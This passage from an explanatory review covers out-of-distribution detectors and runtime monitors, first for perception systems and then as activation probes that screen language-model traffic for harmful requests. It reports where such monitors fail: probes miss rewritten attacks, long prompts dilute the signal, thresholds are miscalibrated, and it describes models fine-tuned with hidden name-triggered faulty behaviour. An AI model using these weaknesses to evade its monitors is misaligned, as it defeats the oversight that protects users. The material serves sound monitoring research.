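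A monitor can use another sensor to catch objects that a detector misses, without being trained on failures. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a detector's output with that of a second camera, or check a labelled image against laser distance measurements. Others look for objects that flicker in and out of successive video frames, but they cannot catch an object that the detector never finds.

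### What a safety case needs from a detector

Engineers usually justify a safety-critical system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They identify the hazards, work out how each component could contribute to them, and give each component its own requirements. The argument holds only within the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* therefore gives OOD detection a role both before release, when it can expose gaps in the training data or in the specified domain, and afterwards, when it can check whether the argument's assumptions still hold and log any violations.

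The review's example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign with enough examples because its training settings favoured overall accuracy. The network can make the same wrong prediction in all three cases, but the remedies differ: limiting where the car may drive, collecting more data, or changing the training. An OOD score alone doesn't identify which remedy is needed.

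Turning a safety goal into a check is also harder for a learned model. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A simple rule can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. A car can't stop for every obstacle, and must respond differently to a pedestrian and a moving vehicle. A laser doesn't distinguish them well enough and raw pixels have no direct meaning, so the check has to involve the perception model itself. The check could also account for speed and distance, since some perception errors are dangerous only in certain traffic situations.

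The monitor itself must be shown to be reliable. Engineers traditionally keep monitors simple so that they can be highly reliable, and Dario and colleagues note that rule-based checks on position or weather can be verified and certified. A monitor such as KGFP adds two learned encoders and a second large network, which may themselves fail. The monitors most closely tied to the model's errors may therefore be the hardest to justify in a safety case.

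SOTIF, a road-vehicle specification published in 2019, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector that misclassifies an object. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers try to discover the unknown unsafe situations and then make the known ones safe. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) argues that driving in an environment unlike the training data is a major hazard of this kind, and that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for a monitor.

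Their experiment shows why one successful test of such a monitor isn't enough. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, saved each one every ten passes through the data, and applied three detectors (MSP, ODIN and OpenMax) to every saved version. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Neither accuracy nor training loss indicated which version would detect outliers well.

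The differences were largest on random noise. With MSP, the best version of DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 99.0, while the best version of VGG16 had 33.0. With ODIN, VGG16's AUROC was 5.5, so it ranked nearly all the noise as more familiar than real photographs.

Poor settings could explain some of the variation for ODIN and OpenMax, since Henriksson and colleagues tuned them once per network rather than for every saved version. MSP has no settings, yet it varied too. The comparison mixes four architectures and different stages of training, so it doesn't show how much a single network would change after a routine update. But it does show that the safety case for a retrained network needs a new monitor test, even if the network's accuracy is the same.

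### Evidence from operation

A *replay* test passes stored images through the model and the monitor. The runway, missed-person and CIFAR-10 experiments are replays. Replay can measure how many errors a monitor rejects, but the rejections have no consequences. In a *simulation*, a fallback can change what happens next, so the test can show that braking was too late or unnecessary. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. Cai and Koutsoukos tested video monitors on simulated drives, but even a realistic simulator includes only the unexpected events that its developers put in.

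*Field data* come from a system in use. A small example is MonuMAI, a public app that identifies the architectural style of monuments. It recognises four styles found in Spain: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. More than 3,500 people have taken part, and the project has gathered over 11,700 photographs. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes what users submitted during more than four years of operation.

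Users sent blurred and rotated photographs, and pictures of ordinary buildings, monuments in other styles or no building at all. Some deliberately tried to fool the app with reflections or repeated patterns. The app already had a simple safeguard that rejected an image if an object detector found no architectural elements in it. But the detector often found elements that weren't there, so the safeguard let through images it should have rejected.

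The replacement runs four narrower checks in sequence. The first tests whether the image is an ordinary colour photograph, the second whether it shows a building, the third whether the building is a monument, and the fourth whether its style is one of the four known styles. The fourth check uses the entropy of the style classifier, which the developers retrained with monuments from elsewhere as outliers. Knowing which check an image failed also helps in deciding what to do with it, since a monument in an unknown style may be worth keeping as training data but a picture of a cat is not.

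In tests, the first stage passed 97.8% of ordinary photographs and stopped 90.3% of the other images. The second passed 98.0% of buildings, with an AUROC of 97.7. Every stage can also reject valid images, and if the errors of these two were independent, together they would reject about 4% of valid photographs before the system checked for a monument.

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying images after the fact, not by observing the new system in service. Most of the images were user uploads, and the rest came from Wikimedia. They selected the images so that every category was well represented, and 84% of the test set is unfamiliar. The unfamiliar share of actual uploads could be very different, and the precision of the alarms depends on it. Mislabeling an architectural style also harms nobody, so the app provides no evidence about how fallbacks perform when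 errors could cause harm.

Companies that test automated cars publish field data in disengagement reports, which record when the automated system gave up control or a driver took over. Ferreira and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that weather and lighting affect perception, and describe a monitor by Kuhn and colleagues that learned to predict disengagements from recordings of earlier ones. Disengagements are imperfect labels for model errors, because a cautious driver may take over when the model is right, and an error that nobody notices goes unrecorded.

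Judging a monitor in service requires knowing its alarms per hour, the share of them that were justified, the errors it missed and the outcome of each fallback. The missed errors are the hardest to count, because someone has to check a sample of the cases in which the monitor raised no alarm. None of the studies discussed here reports all four measures for a car, an aircraft or a clinic. For example, the comparison of energy and Mahalanobis distance on colon and kidney tissue used archived images, so no pathologist had to decide what to do with a flagged slide.

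## Monitors that read the activations of language models

A language model such as Claude or Gemini also ends in a linear head and a softmax, but its classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A high top probability means that one token is much more likely than the others, not that the request is familiar or safe. The top probability can be close to 1 while the model is writing dangerous instructions and low when it begins a harmless poem.

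The usual confidence score for generated text is *perplexity*, which is low when the model gave a high probability to each token it wrote. *AP-OOD* tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC news. With articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the unfamiliar data, perplexity had an AUROC of 41.7, so the model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar articles. Perplexity worked better for a translation model, with an average AUROC of 72.3 over eight unfamiliar datasets. *AP-OOD* attributes the difference to articles having many good summaries while sentences have few correct translations, so low probabilities in a summary may only reflect a choice between good wordings.

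Developers therefore attach extra heads to the model's *activations*, the vectors that its layers compute for every token. These vectors take the place of an image classifier's features, and the model computes them anyway.

### Known harm and unfamiliar text

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations of labelled examples while the language model stays unchanged. A linear probe computes

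$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. It is a one-vs-rest head with a single class, "harmful". The alternative is a detector fitted only to normal text, such as Mahalanobis distance or a one-class SVM.

A probe trained to detect content about biological weapons may not respond to a request for help with fraud, because nothing in its training requires it to. An unfamiliarity detector might flag that request, but it may also flag a harmless question in a language missing from its fitting data, and it can miss a harmful request phrased like an everyday one. "Normal" is also hard to define for a chat model, because its training data is enormous and often secret. In practice, it means whatever safe text the researchers chose.

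Chen, Kur and colleagues compared both kinds on six models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). They fitted the one-class detectors to safe text, from a pool of about 206,000 examples per model, and tested them on requests for harmful content, toxic language and attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. For four of the models, the table gives AUROC and the percentage of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

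| Model | Linear probe | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | Sparse-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 99.3 / 96.4 | 89.2 / 45.8 | 82.9 / 69.4 | 91.4 / 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2 / 90.5 | 91.3 / 40.9 | 84.1 / 18.5 | 93.7 / 45.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.3 / 94.2 | 90.1 / 64.1 | 88.6 / 51.2 | 85.6 / 26.4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 98.2 / 87.6 | 75.6 / 26.4 | 75.6 / 21.7 | 76.2 / 28.7 |

The probe was trained on labelled unsafe text, so Chen and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound. One-class detectors are meant for harms that nobody has labelled yet, and the table can't show how much worse a probe would perform on those.

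A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2 1.5B reached 98.2, so the activations contain the difference between safe and unsafe text. One-class detectors did poorly on the same model because fitting to safe text alone doesn't reveal which direction separates the two. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found the same problem with images and documents. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the poor one-class results to the quality of the activations.

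The last column is one of Chen and colleagues' own methods. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a small number of active features (around 100 out of 16,384 for some of the models). The detector groups safe texts into clusters and measures a new text's distance to the nearest cluster centre, counting only the features most often active in safe text. Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful detector must exploit the fact that similar texts share active features. The evidence for this is thin, because the detector averaged 90.4 over the five larger models, while a mixture of Gaussians on the raw activations averaged 90.3. A version that chose the features separately for each cluster, which should make more use of this sharing, scored only 79.0.

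A second test shows how much the detector depends on the data it was fitted to. When the safe test data also included two harmless collections absent from the fitting data, the sparse-feature detector's AUROC was between 26.5 and 75.0. On some models, it scored the new harmless text as more anomalous than harmful text. Adjusting the score within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised AUROC to at least 96.2 on every model. But the labelled harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test data, so AUROC could fall again on harmless text about another new subject.

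### Small tests and odd behaviour

Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, fitted a one-class SVM to the hidden-state activations at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The normal texts were about machine learning or AI safety, and the out-of-context texts included a request for a margarita recipe. The SVMs' performance varied by layer and was very good at several layers in each model.

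Pan describes the work as exploratory, and the experiment is too small to show which layers are best. It used 20 texts to fit the SVM, 20 labelled ones to set the threshold and 20 to test it, half of them out of context. With ten texts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The highest AUROC among 30 independent scores of this kind would average about 0.77.

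*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reduces each prompt to a single angle, measured between its activations and the main direction of variation in 200 safe prompts. The OOD score is high when the angle is unusually large or unusually small. Both cases matter because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in another. The AUROC was at least 93.7 on all six model variants. But the harmful prompts' angles varied only about a ninth as much as the safe prompts' angles, so the harmful prompts may have been similar to one another, and a more varied set could be harder to detect.

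A model can also behave unusually on a request that looks ordinary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested the detectors on harder questions with new names from both groups.

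Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 81.6 on Mistral and 74.1 on Llama, but scores varied widely. Some detectors were perfect on addition with either model, while the detectors averaged 52.8 on Llama's sentiment task, barely above chance, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour. An earlier version of the test with only two names was mostly easier, probably because the detectors could recognise the name.

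The choice of score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results with Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each input with its neighbours, and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse features never active in the trusted data. Nearly every detector worked when normal and faulty cases lay far apart in the activations. This is fairly strong evidence that the activations limited detection more than the head did, at least for these artificial tasks.

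### Many tokens, one score

An image classifier has one feature vector per image, but a language model has one per token, and a monitor must combine them. Averaging is the simplest way, but it can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* gives an example with two tokens per text, where the token vectors are close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts and close to (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so a Mahalanobis distance computed from the averages can't separate them.

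*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It learns several query vectors $w_j$, and each gives token $s$, with activations $z_s$, the weight

$$a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot z_r}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour particular tokens. The OOD score rises with

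$$d^2 = \sum_j \Big(w_j\cdot \sum_s a_{js}z_s \;-\; w_j\cdot\mu_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the same kind of weighted average over all the tokens in the training texts.

With a single query of (1, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the familiar tokens have products of 2 and −2 with the query, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the weighted product is 1.93. The training texts as a whole have the same weighted product, so the distance for the familiar tokens is zero. Both unfamiliar tokens have a product of 0, so their squared distance is 1.93², or about 3.7. With $\beta = 0$, every token has the same weight, and if there are also as many queries as entries in the vector, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

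Training needs only familiar text. It makes the distances small while an extra term keeps the queries from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. These are the average AUROC and FPR95 values, computed from the activations for the input text except in the first row:

| Score | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 63.8 / 63.2% | 72.3 / 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis on averaged tokens | 88.4 / 39.7% | 71.0 / 80.5% |
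| Deep SVDD | 91.6 / 27.8% | 69.7 / 83.1% |
| AP-OOD | 98.9 / 4.7% | 74.8 / 75.3% |

AP-OOD's gain on summarisation is large, especially for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where its FPR95 was 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance. The detector had about as many parameters as the Mahalanobis covariance matrix, so its size doesn't explain the gain. The gain on translation was much smaller. AP-OOD's best result there, which used the activations for the output text, still had an FPR95 of 70.4%. The summarisation and translation models are specialised, with clearly defined normal input, and the paper leaves large chat models to future work.

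### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a separate classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that reuse the main model's computation.

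The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 altered versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to defeat an earlier defence. The separate classifiers used for comparison were smaller models from the same Claude 3 Sonnet family.

A *mean-token probe* averages the activations before applying the linear classifier, so a short harmful passage can disappear in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and a probe applied to each token would give 0.01 everywhere except for ten consecutive tokens at 0.9. Averaging the activations also averages the logits, and the result is 0.011. The *moving-average probe* instead scores each token and updates

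$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1},$$

then takes the highest $m_t$ as the prompt's score. In the example this is 0.899.

Two other monitors append a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. One, the *suffix probe*, reads the activations at the last token of that question. The other, which takes more compute, retrains a copy of the model's final layer to answer the question and leaves the original layer in place for normal use.

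| Monitor | Added compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-token probe | 0.1% | worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | similar to or slightly better than one costing 25% |

The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. Cunningham and colleagues measured detection only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives half the weight to rates between 0.1% and 1%. A monitor for millions of mostly harmless requests has to operate in that range, but an ordinary AUROC gives it less than 1% of the weight.

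Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The partly retrained models also fitted data similar to their training set less well than separate classifiers with equal test performance. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model's activations generalise better to new kinds of prompt, which again suggests that the features matter more than the size of the head.

A monitor that uses little compute can also select which prompts go to one that uses more. If the first monitor uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the two together use 5.1% of the main model's compute on harmless prompts. In the tests, such pairs used less than a tenth of the compute of the classifier alone, with no significant loss of detection.

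The main caveat is that nobody had attacked these monitors directly; the 2,500 prompts were written to attack other models and defences. Probes might hold up less well than separate classifiers against attackers who adapt to them, and Cunningham and colleagues call for testing this before anyone relies on the results.

### Long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter text and tested them on prompts with a short request among whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

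| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention in short windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

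The averaged probe misses nearly every attack. The moving-average probe detects them, but it produces many false alarms because it takes the highest of a million scores. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Attention pooling fails on long prompts because softmax weights must sum to one. A revealing token whose attention score is 10 higher than every other token's gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only 2.4% among 900,000. The windowed version computes the weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a longer prompt doesn't dilute the revealing token's weight. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

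Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error of all the monitors in Kramár and colleagues' table, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The windowed probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21%. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

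### A probe on production traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's later system, which runs a linear probe on every exchange as the model writes its answer. The probe reads activations from all the model's layers. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

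Each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe's output towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. The loss used here weights each position by the exponential of its logit, averaged over 16 tokens, so positions that look harmless to the probe contribute little to the loss. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight and a heavy penalty.

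For one month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges based on the combined score. It used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran its classifier on every exchange. The flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the flags were justified.

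People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat this system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems compared. This partly addresses the caveat about the 2025 study, but the attempts tested the probe and the larger classifier together, so they don't show how well the probe would do alone. On a fixed set of past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than a second separate classifier's did, which may be why combining the probe with the larger classifier worked well.

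### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Small numerical changes in how a model runs seem harmless. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one combination of batch size and numerical precision and tested them under others. At the prompt, 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

Changing the data has a much larger effect. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one collection of maths problems had an AUROC of 63.0 on another. Safety probes transferred between two collections of harmful and harmless text averaged 78.3. Describing activations relative to a set of anchor examples raised the maths AUROC to 75.3 but left the safety AUROC almost unchanged at 77.9.

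A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss every unsafe case at the threshold chosen for raising alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that had just read malicious instructions in a tool's output. The monitor used the activations to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. Its AUROC was 92.2, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. This can happen when a few safe cases in the calibration data score higher than every unsafe case in the test data. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

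False alarms are harder to avoid when a monitor is scored on a group of attempts. Each of Gao's cases contained ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on a safe attempt was enough to count against the monitor. If each safe attempt had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts were independent, ten safe attempts would produce at least one alarm about 40% of the time. A threshold that produces few false alarms on single requests can therefore produce far too many for an agent that makes dozens of requests.

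Thirty-eight cases is below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Setting the threshold also requires enough data. A developer who sets it at the highest calibration score needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, because the chance that none of 59 cases falls in the top 5% of scores is just under 5%. In another of Gao's tests, on an agent that used web applications, the monitor had an AUROC of 87.4 but only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms.
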